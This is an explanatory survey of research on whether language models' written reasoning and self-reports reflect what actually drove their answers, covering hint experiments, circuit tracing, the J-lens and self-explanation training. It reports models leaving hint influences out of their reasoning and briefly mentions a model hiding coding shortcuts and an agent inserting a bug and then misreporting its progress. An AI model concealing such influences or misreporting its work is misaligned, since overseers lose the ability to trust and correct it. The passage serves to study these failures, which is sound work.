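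The training can also change what the model does. *Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes revelation, where the model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows why, from replacement, where both the reasoning and the behaviour change. In a coding experiment with a model that had learned to hide its shortcuts, the training raised the share of programs that really worked from 11% to 49%. Swapping the written reasoning between the old and new versions showed that most of this gain was replacement. The new version wrote different reasoning, and the old version could also turn that reasoning into working code.

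## Does the written reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

A model's written reasoning can help produce its answer and still leave out something else that affected the answer. Readers can't detect the omission from the text alone, so researchers introduce an influence themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

### The hint experiment

Suppose a researcher asks a model which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon, and offers (A) methane, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon and (D) carbon dioxide. The model reasons for a few sentences and picks nitrogen, which is correct. The researcher then asks again in a fresh conversation, with one line added: "A Stanford professor believes the answer is A." The model picks methane. Its reasoning describes Titan's methane lakes and rain and concludes that methane must make up most of the atmosphere too, without mentioning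 the professor.

Only the added line differs between the two prompts, so it probably changed the answer. The researcher repeats this with 500 questions, keeps the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option, and counts how often the reasoning mentions the hint. If the answer changed in 120 cases and the reasoning mentions the hint in 42, the disclosure rate is 42/120, or 35%. The researcher leaves out the other 380 questions because the model either didn't switch to the hinted option or had already chosen it without the hint.

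Random sampling can also change a model's answer. To reduce this problem, *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly, then adds hints that suggest a wrong answer. Without a list of options, the model is unlikely to arrive at the hinted answer by chance.

The experiment also misses some influence. Du and colleagues added a hint to 100 questions. The model switched to the suggested answer in 58 cases, had already chosen it in 37 and did not choose it in 5. In those 37 cases the answer stayed the same, but far fewer reasoning steps affected it once the hint was there. A hint can apparently replace some of the reasoning's influence on an answer without changing the answer, and a disclosure rate leaves those cases out.

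### Disclosure rates from 2023 to 2026

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of test. In one version, the prompt began with solved examples whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on a new question. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models never mentioned the pattern and wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers.

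In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models questions from MMLU and GPQA with six kinds of hint. The hints included a user's tentative opinion, solved examples with the desired answers marked by a symbol, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. When a hint seemed to have swayed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

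These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Barez and colleagues cite another 2025 experiment, by Chua and Evans, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' 39% to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model since then, and a broader definition of acknowledging a hint.

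Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found 10,276 answers that had switched to a hinted option. The share of these answers whose reasoning disclosed the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. Young used two methods to measure disclosure. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. The other searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

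| Hint | Changed answers | Disclosed, Claude as judge | Disclosed, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's metadata gives it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

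The professor hint has the highest disclosure rate when measured by keyword search and the second-lowest when Claude is the judge. A model can mention the professor and then argue as if the opinion made no difference. A keyword search counts that as disclosure, but Claude, the stricter judge, does not. Young concludes that models disclose social pressure least and rule-breaking most, but that ranking holds only with Claude as judge.

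Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on what the hint suggests. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Readers who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt only asked the model to select one option, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

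*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and larger models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Its prompts supplied information about the user's outlook instead of suggesting an answer. In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt shows whether the user is liberal or conservative. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

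For answers that took the user's side, the researchers counted how often the reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models mentioned it less often when the information came through a tool instead of the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The drop from user message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

A low disclosure rate matters less if the model rarely follows the preference, as was the case for OLMo with information from tools. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of all cases in which the model follows the preference without recording the decision:

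undisclosed share = share that follow × (1 − disclosure rate)

In the invented experiment with 500 questions, this is 0.24 × 0.65 = 0.156, or 78 questions. On this measure, tool outputs were still worse than user messages for all 15 models, by 3 to 21 points. Some of these cases may be coincidences, in which the answer matched the preference by chance and there was no influence to disclose. Each preference had only two sides, and 43% to 58% of answers matched it, depending on the condition.

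Asking for disclosure didn't reliably help. An instruction to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap in openness between information from a tool and information in the user's message for seven models, but widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models became less open about information in the user's message.

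### Contradictions without a planted hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for influences that models leave out of their written reasoning, without planting any themselves. They asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no, writing that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it again answered no, but wrote that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

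Either argument might convince someone who saw only one, but together they show that the model wasn't applying a consistent standard. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues think an unmentioned tendency to answer no (or yes, for other kinds of question) comes first and the argument follows.

They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, as it did here (99% and 37%). The model had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points across similar questions. And it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that tendency.

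Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% met these conditions for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models that reason at length had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These low rates mean that a preference for yes or no rarely decides the answer. The reasoning may still be unfaithful in other ways, since these last two models often failed to disclose planted hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

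Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the contradictions. Changing the order of the names may change which facts the model recalls, and the written reasoning may then accurately reflect how the model used those facts. But they also found that probes could partly detect the bias in the model's activations before the reasoning began. This is evidence against that explanation, though it doesn't show that the answer was already fixed.

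### Why one line of reasoning may not match the computation

Barez and colleagues argue that we should expect written reasoning to omit some influences because of how transformers work. Many parts of each layer operate at the same time, and several may work towards the same answer by different routes. A model asked for the square root of 144 might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure for finding roots, and match the question to similar ones from its training. If one route is blocked, another can still produce the answer. Written reasoning presents steps one after another, so it usually describes only one route, even when others had a large effect on the answer.

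They conclude that written reasoning isn't enough to explain a model's behaviour unless researchers also test it, for example by planting hints, altering steps or intervening on activations. They define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how those factors relate. It doesn't have to describe every internal operation. The paper's first version, from 2025, defined faithfulness more loosely, as reasoning that is procedurally correct and accurately reflects the model's decision process.

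The argument about parallel routes is a good reason to expect gaps, but it doesn't show that the routes a model does describe are wrong. It also explains some gaps better than others. A mixture of recall and calculation may be hard to put into a sentence, but "a professor suggested A" is only four words, so if a model leaves that out, the difficulty of describing parallel computation is probably not the reason. The argument is also weaker for hard problems, where written reasoning can be a necessary part of the computation, as Barez and colleagues accept. They say faithfulness should be judged task by task.

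They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought to see how many rely on written reasoning as an explanation. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of the computation. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

### Is an incomplete explanation false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a few sentences summarising a transformer's parallel computation must leave things out. They conclude that an explanation is incomplete if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer, but that the omission doesn't show that the reasons it gives played no part.

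The 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* had already pointed out that people also don't list every factor behind a decision. Barez and colleagues respond that people's explanations in critical fields can be checked against documents and other evidence, that training can teach models to keep their real reasons out of the text, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways they may not inspect a person's mind. These are good reasons to demand more from models than from people, but they don't settle whether an omission makes the rest of an explanation false.

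Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If a faithful explanation has to include every important factor, one that leaves out a decisive hint is unfaithful by definition. But if an explanation can be faithful without being complete, researchers still have to find out whether the stated reasons influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested this in three ways, mostly on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with some checks on two larger ones.

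The first experiment was the ordinary one with hints, using a professor's opinion, a metadata tag, or black squares that marked the suggested option. In the smaller models, the reasoning failed to mention the hint in about 80% or more of the cases where the answer changed. The next experiment, a version of a test by Lanham and colleagues, replaced the reasoning with three dots in each of these cases where the hint went unmentioned, to check whether the model still gave the hinted answer.

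| Model | Hint | Question set | Silent chains tested | Answer changed without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Professor | ARC-Easy | 1,181 | 531 (45%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | Professor | StrategyQA | 83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Metadata | OpenbookQA | 471 | 1 (0.2%) |
| Qwen-3-32B | Professor | OpenbookQA | 55 | 31 (56%) |
| Qwen-3-32B | Black squares | OpenbookQA | 65 | 47 (72%) |

Another measure comes from training the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checking whether the answer it gives without writing any reasoning changes. On ARC-Easy with the professor hint, forgetting at least one of the steps changed the answer in 54 of 83 usable cases for Llama-3.2-3B (65%) and 239 of 711 for Gemma-3-4B (34%).

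Zaman and Srivastava call these chains faithful by the other measures. That description is generous, because the measures test whether the text affects the answer, not whether it gives the right reasons. The paragraph about methane lakes might be essential to the model's choice of methane, but a reader still wouldn't know that the professor prompted that choice. The results do show that reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the influence, though the range from almost 0% to 72% shows that this isn't always the case.

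### Asking again

The second test is whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each question with a hint and kept the n responses that gave the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, then:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula gives the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions the hint. The researchers averaged this probability over questions. If 4 of 40 responses mention the hint (n = 40, c = 4), faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 88%.

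For the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. At k = 32, Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B both exceeded 80% on every question set tested. For the metadata and black-square hints, most models' results barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the steep rise for the professor hint as a sign that the professor was part of the model's reasoning all along and that individual responses happened to leave it out. They argue that if mentions were random, the curves for all three hints should have risen similarly.

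This is weaker evidence than the 90% suggests. By definition, faithful@k can't fall as k grows, and it rises whenever some but not all of the responses mention the hint. The invented example reaches 88% even though nine in ten responses don't mention it. A flat curve may only mean that the model almost never mentions that kind of hint. The measure shows that a model *can* disclose a hint, which is useful to someone who samples many responses, but a user normally reads only one.

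Errors in detecting mentions also matter, because one false detection among 16 responses counts as a success. Zaman and Srivastava compared their automated judge with 100 cases they had labelled by hand. Only 36% of the responses it flagged acknowledged the hint's influence, and it found only 31% of the responses that acknowledged it. They got similar results when they repeated the dots and forgetting tests on responses that didn't contain even the hint's words, but this check doesn't cover faithful@k.

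### Following the hint through the reasoning

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which the hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays nearly the same. The influence then goes straight from the prompt to the answer. But a hint can also change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava's third test separates the two routes by combining prompts and reasoning from different runs. With p as the probability of the hinted answer:

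direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − p(plain prompt, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(plain prompt, new reasoning) − p(plain prompt, original reasoning)

In the Titan example, suppose the model gives methane a probability of 5% after the plain question and the original reasoning. Adding the professor to the prompt but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 30%, so the direct effect is 25 percentage points. Removing the professor but using the new paragraph about methane lakes raises it to 45%, so the indirect effect is 40 points. Much of the professor's influence therefore comes through the new paragraph, even though it never mentions the professor.

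The professor hint had an indirect effect clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect for the metadata tag, which gives the answer, and usually smaller for the black squares. In Qwen-3-32B, the metadata tag had a negative indirect effect, meaning the new reasoning made the hinted answer less likely, so the hint must have worked some other way.

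*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found a similar difference in timing. It tracked the probability of a planted answer through reasoning that never mentioned the planted material. The probability typically reached 50% about a third of the way through when the material was misleading evidence, and about 72% of the way through when it was just an answer. The paper did not include a matching comparison with ordinary reasoning, so the later rise may partly reflect when models usually settle on an answer.

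A hint that influences the answer by shaping the written reasoning is hard to detect by reading it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes reasoning as a series of choices about which point to make next. Hidden information can influence these choices while each step remains plausible, so a reader checking for logical errors may find none. The methane lakes, for example, are real, and a model could mention them without having seen a hint.

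### What an omission ruins

Omitting an influence does little harm to someone who only wants to check the answer. The argument about methane lakes can be tested against measurements of Titan's atmosphere, and it fails whether or not a professor prompted it. A doctor can likewise check a diagnosis against the textbook reasons a model gives, even if the model copied the diagnosis from similar cases. But Barez and colleagues warn that such reasons can hide systematic errors, since a doctor who finds them sound has no cause to look for the copying.

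Written reasoning is much less useful for ruling out an influence. In the invented experiment, the hint changed 120 of 500 answers, or 24%. Suppose the reasoning mentions the hint in 42 of those 120 responses and in none of the other 380. The hint then changed the answer in 78 of the 458 responses that don't mention it, or 17%. So the lack of a mention lowers the chance that the hint changed the answer only from 24% to 17%. An auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's name affected a decision has to change the name and run the model again. A mention is more useful, because the auditor then knows what to test.

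Omissions also mislead people who want to correct a model. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, misclassifies them as a static sign, and writes in its reasoning that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers relying on that reasoning would look for a detection failure and miss the classification error. In the Titan case, teaching the model more about methane wouldn't stop it from deferring to professors.

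Whether the stated reasons are false or just incomplete depends on whether they contributed to the answer. Barez and colleagues call reasoning that hides a hint's influence "actively misleading", but that is too broad if the reasoning carried part of the hint's effect. If the indirect effect were 40 points, the methane argument would be a real but partial explanation of the model's choice. If the effect were zero or negative, as with Qwen-3-32B and the metadata tag, it would be wrong to give that argument as the reason. Readers can't tell from the text which case applies, because the same paragraph could appear in either.

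## Can a model report how it worked something out?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in 2024, answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which is the method taught in schools. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside the model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that it had used a different method.

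### Two routes to 95

The model answered in one word, with no written reasoning, so it had to do the sum within its layers. Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel pathways. One estimated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits. The model had memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the pathways make 95 the most likely answer, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

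| Part of the sum | What the tracing found | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | A memorised rule: 6 and 9 give a 5 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
| Carry | None | Carry the 1 |
| Size | An estimate: near 92 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |

The model's account is roughly right about the last digit, but it leaves out the estimate and includes a carry that the tracing didn't find. The researchers traced the sum both on its own and in the conversation where they asked for the explanation. They found the same pathways both times, so the model hadn't switched to the school method for the conversation.

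The last-digit rule also operates in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. To predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model can add 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, and get 1995. When the researchers replaced the rule for 6 and 9 with the rule for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the rule affects what the model writes in at least this case.

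### How the tracing works and what it misses

*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so the researchers train a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. The researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

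For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand to produce a diagram called an attribution graph. The graph describes the substitute model, so they then test it on the original model. For example, the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas" runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the original model answered "Sacramento".

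The graphs leave out a lot. The substitute copies the original model's attention patterns, so a graph can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. The substitute also doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly, and the researchers include the difference in the graph as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in those the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does.

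The addition graph is therefore good evidence that the estimate and the last-digit rule contribute to the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model never carries, because a carry could occur in the part the graph misses. Even then, the model's explanation would be incomplete, since it doesn't mention the estimate.

### Why the model describes the school method

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, in which people carry the 1. It learned to add through small changes to its weights that made the right number more likely, regardless of the internal method. Learning to predict text doesn't involve comparing the explanation with the method. A model that did carry the 1 would probably write the same explanation, so the explanation is weak evidence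 of which method a model used.

People make similar mistakes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misreported the causes of their own behaviour. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often answer such questions with a general theory of why someone would act that way, so they give much the same reasons as an outside observer would.

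The comparison fits the addition case, since anyone asked to guess how Claude added 36 and 59 would probably describe carrying. But the errors may have different origins. The shoppers got their theories from living among other people and watching themselves, while the model learned its explanation from people's descriptions of a method it may never use internally.

### Naming a concept that researchers have injected

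A model that explains one answer wrongly may still give other reports that depend on its internal states. Researchers can test this by changing the model's activations in a known way and asking the model about the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey used steering to add the vector for a concept to a model's activations, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective settings. It almost never reported a thought when none had been injected, so it wasn't succeeding just by always saying yes.

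Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used an easier version of the test on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote the beginning of the model's reply, including the claim that it had detected a thought, and had the model name the thought. When they injected the vector for "lightning" into the user's message, the model named lightning. The word didn't appear earlier in the reply, so the injection hadn't just made the model write "lightning" at the first opportunity. Across many concepts, the model named the right one in most trials.

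In this version the model can't report that it found nothing. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". The test therefore shows that Sonnet 4.5 can name something in its activations when prompted, but not that it can recognise when someone has put something there.

### Finding what a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic also wanted to know which internal states a model can report. They developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which builds on vocabulary projection. Vocabulary projection skips the layers between an activation and the output, and the J-lens corrects for the usual effect of those layers.

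The correction uses a Jacobian, a table showing how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. The researchers compute how a small change to the residual stream h at a given layer and position t affects the final layer at the same position and every later one. They then average over positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

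The lens uses this average to give every token a score, where W is the output matrix and norm rescales the vector:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

In the three-word model from earlier, vocabulary projection reads a middle-layer vector of (1, 2) as "no", because the second number is the score for "no". But if the later layers usually swap the two numbers, the J-lens would turn (1, 2) into (2, 1) and read it as "yes".

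Averaging over many texts identifies words that an activation tends to make the model write at some point, even if the model doesn't write them in a particular text. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector at each layer. Only about 25 of these vectors are noticeably active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a small number of these vectors can describe.

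In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This is partly to be expected, because the lens selects vectors for their effect on the model's output.

In a stricter test, the researchers started with concept vectors they had found without the lens. They split each vector into its J-space component, which carried only 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same strength and used each separately to try to replace the item the model was representing with a new one. The J-space component brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. So most of what the model represents about a concept seems to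 have little direct effect on whether the model can name that concept.

### Swapping a step in silent reasoning

The J-lens also finds intermediate results that the model uses but doesn't write. When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps changed the answer to match the new step 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

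This test may be flawed, because the vector for "ant" might already partly encode "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. The researchers checked this by comparing swaps of the intermediate step with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swapping the step worked earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs.

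A model can also write an argument that conflicts with what the lens shows. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started its reply with the option it had previously rejected. Right after that option, the lens strongly showed the word "BUT". Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option as if it had chosen it, with no sign of an objection in its text. When the researchers inserted factual errors or preferences that were clearly wrong for some other person, the model argued for them only 3% of the time.

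### Computation outside the J-space

Many tasks don't seem to depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly all the answers that required naming the language or reasoning about it, but had little effect on the other tasks.

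In that experiment the language appeared in the lens even when the task didn't depend on it. By contrast, the lens showed no numbers while the model continued a text so that its lines broke at about the right width, even though this requires some record of how many characters each line contains. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

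A model can therefore use information in a form it can't directly report, and form a reportable version when someone asks. This makes correct self-reports harder to interpret. The answer "46" was accurate, but it came from a number in the J-space that played no part in breaking the lines.

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Even the most extensive removal hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions or on judging whether a text was positive, but it reduced accuracy to near zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold some of the information the J-space would otherwise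 have to hold, which fits the earlier evidence that written reasoning can be part of the computation.

### What outside researchers made of it

The paper compares the J-space to a *global workspace*. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its processing in separate, unconscious systems, and people become conscious of information when it reaches a workspace that all these systems can use. The paper compares only how information is used, and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

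Anthropic invited responses from several specialists. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues were mostly favourable in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, but objected to parts of the argument. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, pointed out that information should enter a workspace abruptly, which the draft hadn't shown. They also thought 25 active concepts was high compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in mind.

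Anthropic responded with more experiments. In one, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in different proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the model, they mostly settled on one country or the other. In another experiment, the model read long lists of unrelated words, and only about six of them appeared in the lens at a time. Dehaene and Naccache accepted that this suggested a limited capacity but said it was still unclear whether the limits resemble those in people.

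In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness accepted that some of the model's representations are unusually available for reasoning and report, but they were less sure that these form a single system. The J-lens selects vectors that influence future words, so we should expect them to have wide effects even if they work through separate mechanisms. This objection matters more for the comparison with the brain than for self-explanation, because a model could report many of its intermediate results whether or not they share a workspace.

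The results may not apply to every model. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the evidence for a kind of working memory convincing and repeated several experiments on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping vectors had a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reported. Experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the set-up or because Qwen was less capable. On questions with an unstated step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step, so this experiment didn't confirm that Qwen had used the step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy.

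The lens also has gaps, which the paper acknowledges. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It shows which concepts are active but not how they relate to each other. Its output is almost entirely unreadable in the first third of the layers, and the researchers can't make sense of some results in later layers. A concept's absence from the lens's output is therefore weak evidence that the model can't report it.

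### Training a model to describe its own computation

Ordinary training doesn't check a model's explanations against its internal methods. One remedy is to train on explanations that researchers have checked. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They ran experiments on a model, turned the results into short descriptions, and trained a copy of the model to produce those descriptions. The original stayed fixed, so the copy learned to describe what it had been like before this training.

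One task used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end. The copy had to predict whether the original model's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. In another task, the researchers replaced some of the original model's activations with ones from a different prompt. For example, while the original was completing "Paris is the capital of", they might use activations from "Rome is the capital of". The copy had to predict whether the original would still write "France" or switch to something else, such as "Italy". In both tasks, the answer changed in about half the cases.

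| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | Hint removed | Activation replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 9% | 5% |

The percentages count only predictions that were right about both whether the answer changed and what it became. Untrained Qwen predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer. Training helped a great deal, and Qwen learned to predict its own behaviour better than Llama did.

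Li and colleagues interpret this advantage as privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals in ways other models can't. The hint result is weak evidence for that. To predict its answer without the hint, Qwen may only need to answer the question again while ignoring the hint, whereas Llama has to guess what Qwen would answer. Qwen could do this without any information about how the hint had influenced it. The activation result is harder to explain this way, but Qwen's lead there was only ten percentage points.

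The researchers also trained models to describe what kinds of text activate particular directions inside Llama-3.1-8B. A language model scored the descriptions out of 100 by comparing them with reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 on its own directions, up from 40 without this training. On the same directions, the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77 and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first trained a way to convert the directions into its own format. Having similar internal representations seems to matter more than being the same model. In that respect, this kind of self-explanation resembles the work of an activation verbalizer, a separate model that describes another model's activations.

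Similarity also made the task quicker to learn. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score and Qwen3-8B only 35%. The reference descriptions came from an automated procedure and contained errors, so a high score doesn't guarantee a correct description. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with direct experiments when the stakes are high.

### Changing behaviour by training what a model would say

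Gurnee and colleagues trained a model's self-reports for a different purpose, using a method they call counterfactual reflection training. If the model reasons silently with concepts it could put into words, training it to say different things about a situation might change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to say anything.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks and stopped it at a random point in each, where they added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model answered with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to give the same answers without them. They trained it only on these answers, never on how to continue the task.

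Afterwards they tested the model without asking it to reflect. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent looking for software bugs had failed to find any and inserted one itself. The model had to write a progress report as that agent. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The other test gave it professional roles with hidden instructions to mislead the user, and its score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

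After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-lens before the model wrote anything. When the researchers removed the vectors for 176 such words, the score for the progress reports rose from 0.07 to 0.22, close to its value before training. Removing them from the untrained model did not change its score. In the role-play test, removing 63 vectors raised the score from 0.05 to 0.23, which reversed only part of the improvement.

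These results support a causal link between what a model is ready to say and what it does. Nanda found them interesting but thought that several other theories could have predicted them too. The results also don't show that the model became better at explaining itself. The training taught it to state principles, and its behaviour moved towards them, but an explanation has to describe what happened, including when the model behaves badly.

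### Reporting a result and reconstructing a method

Opus 4.5 gave the right answer, 49, to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. As it computed the answer, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens ranking one after another. The model may therefore be able to report 21 and 42 as intermediate results, because it represents each in a form it can put into words. But the lens doesn't show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17. As Nanda points out, it shows which variables a model stores, but very little about how the model computes them.

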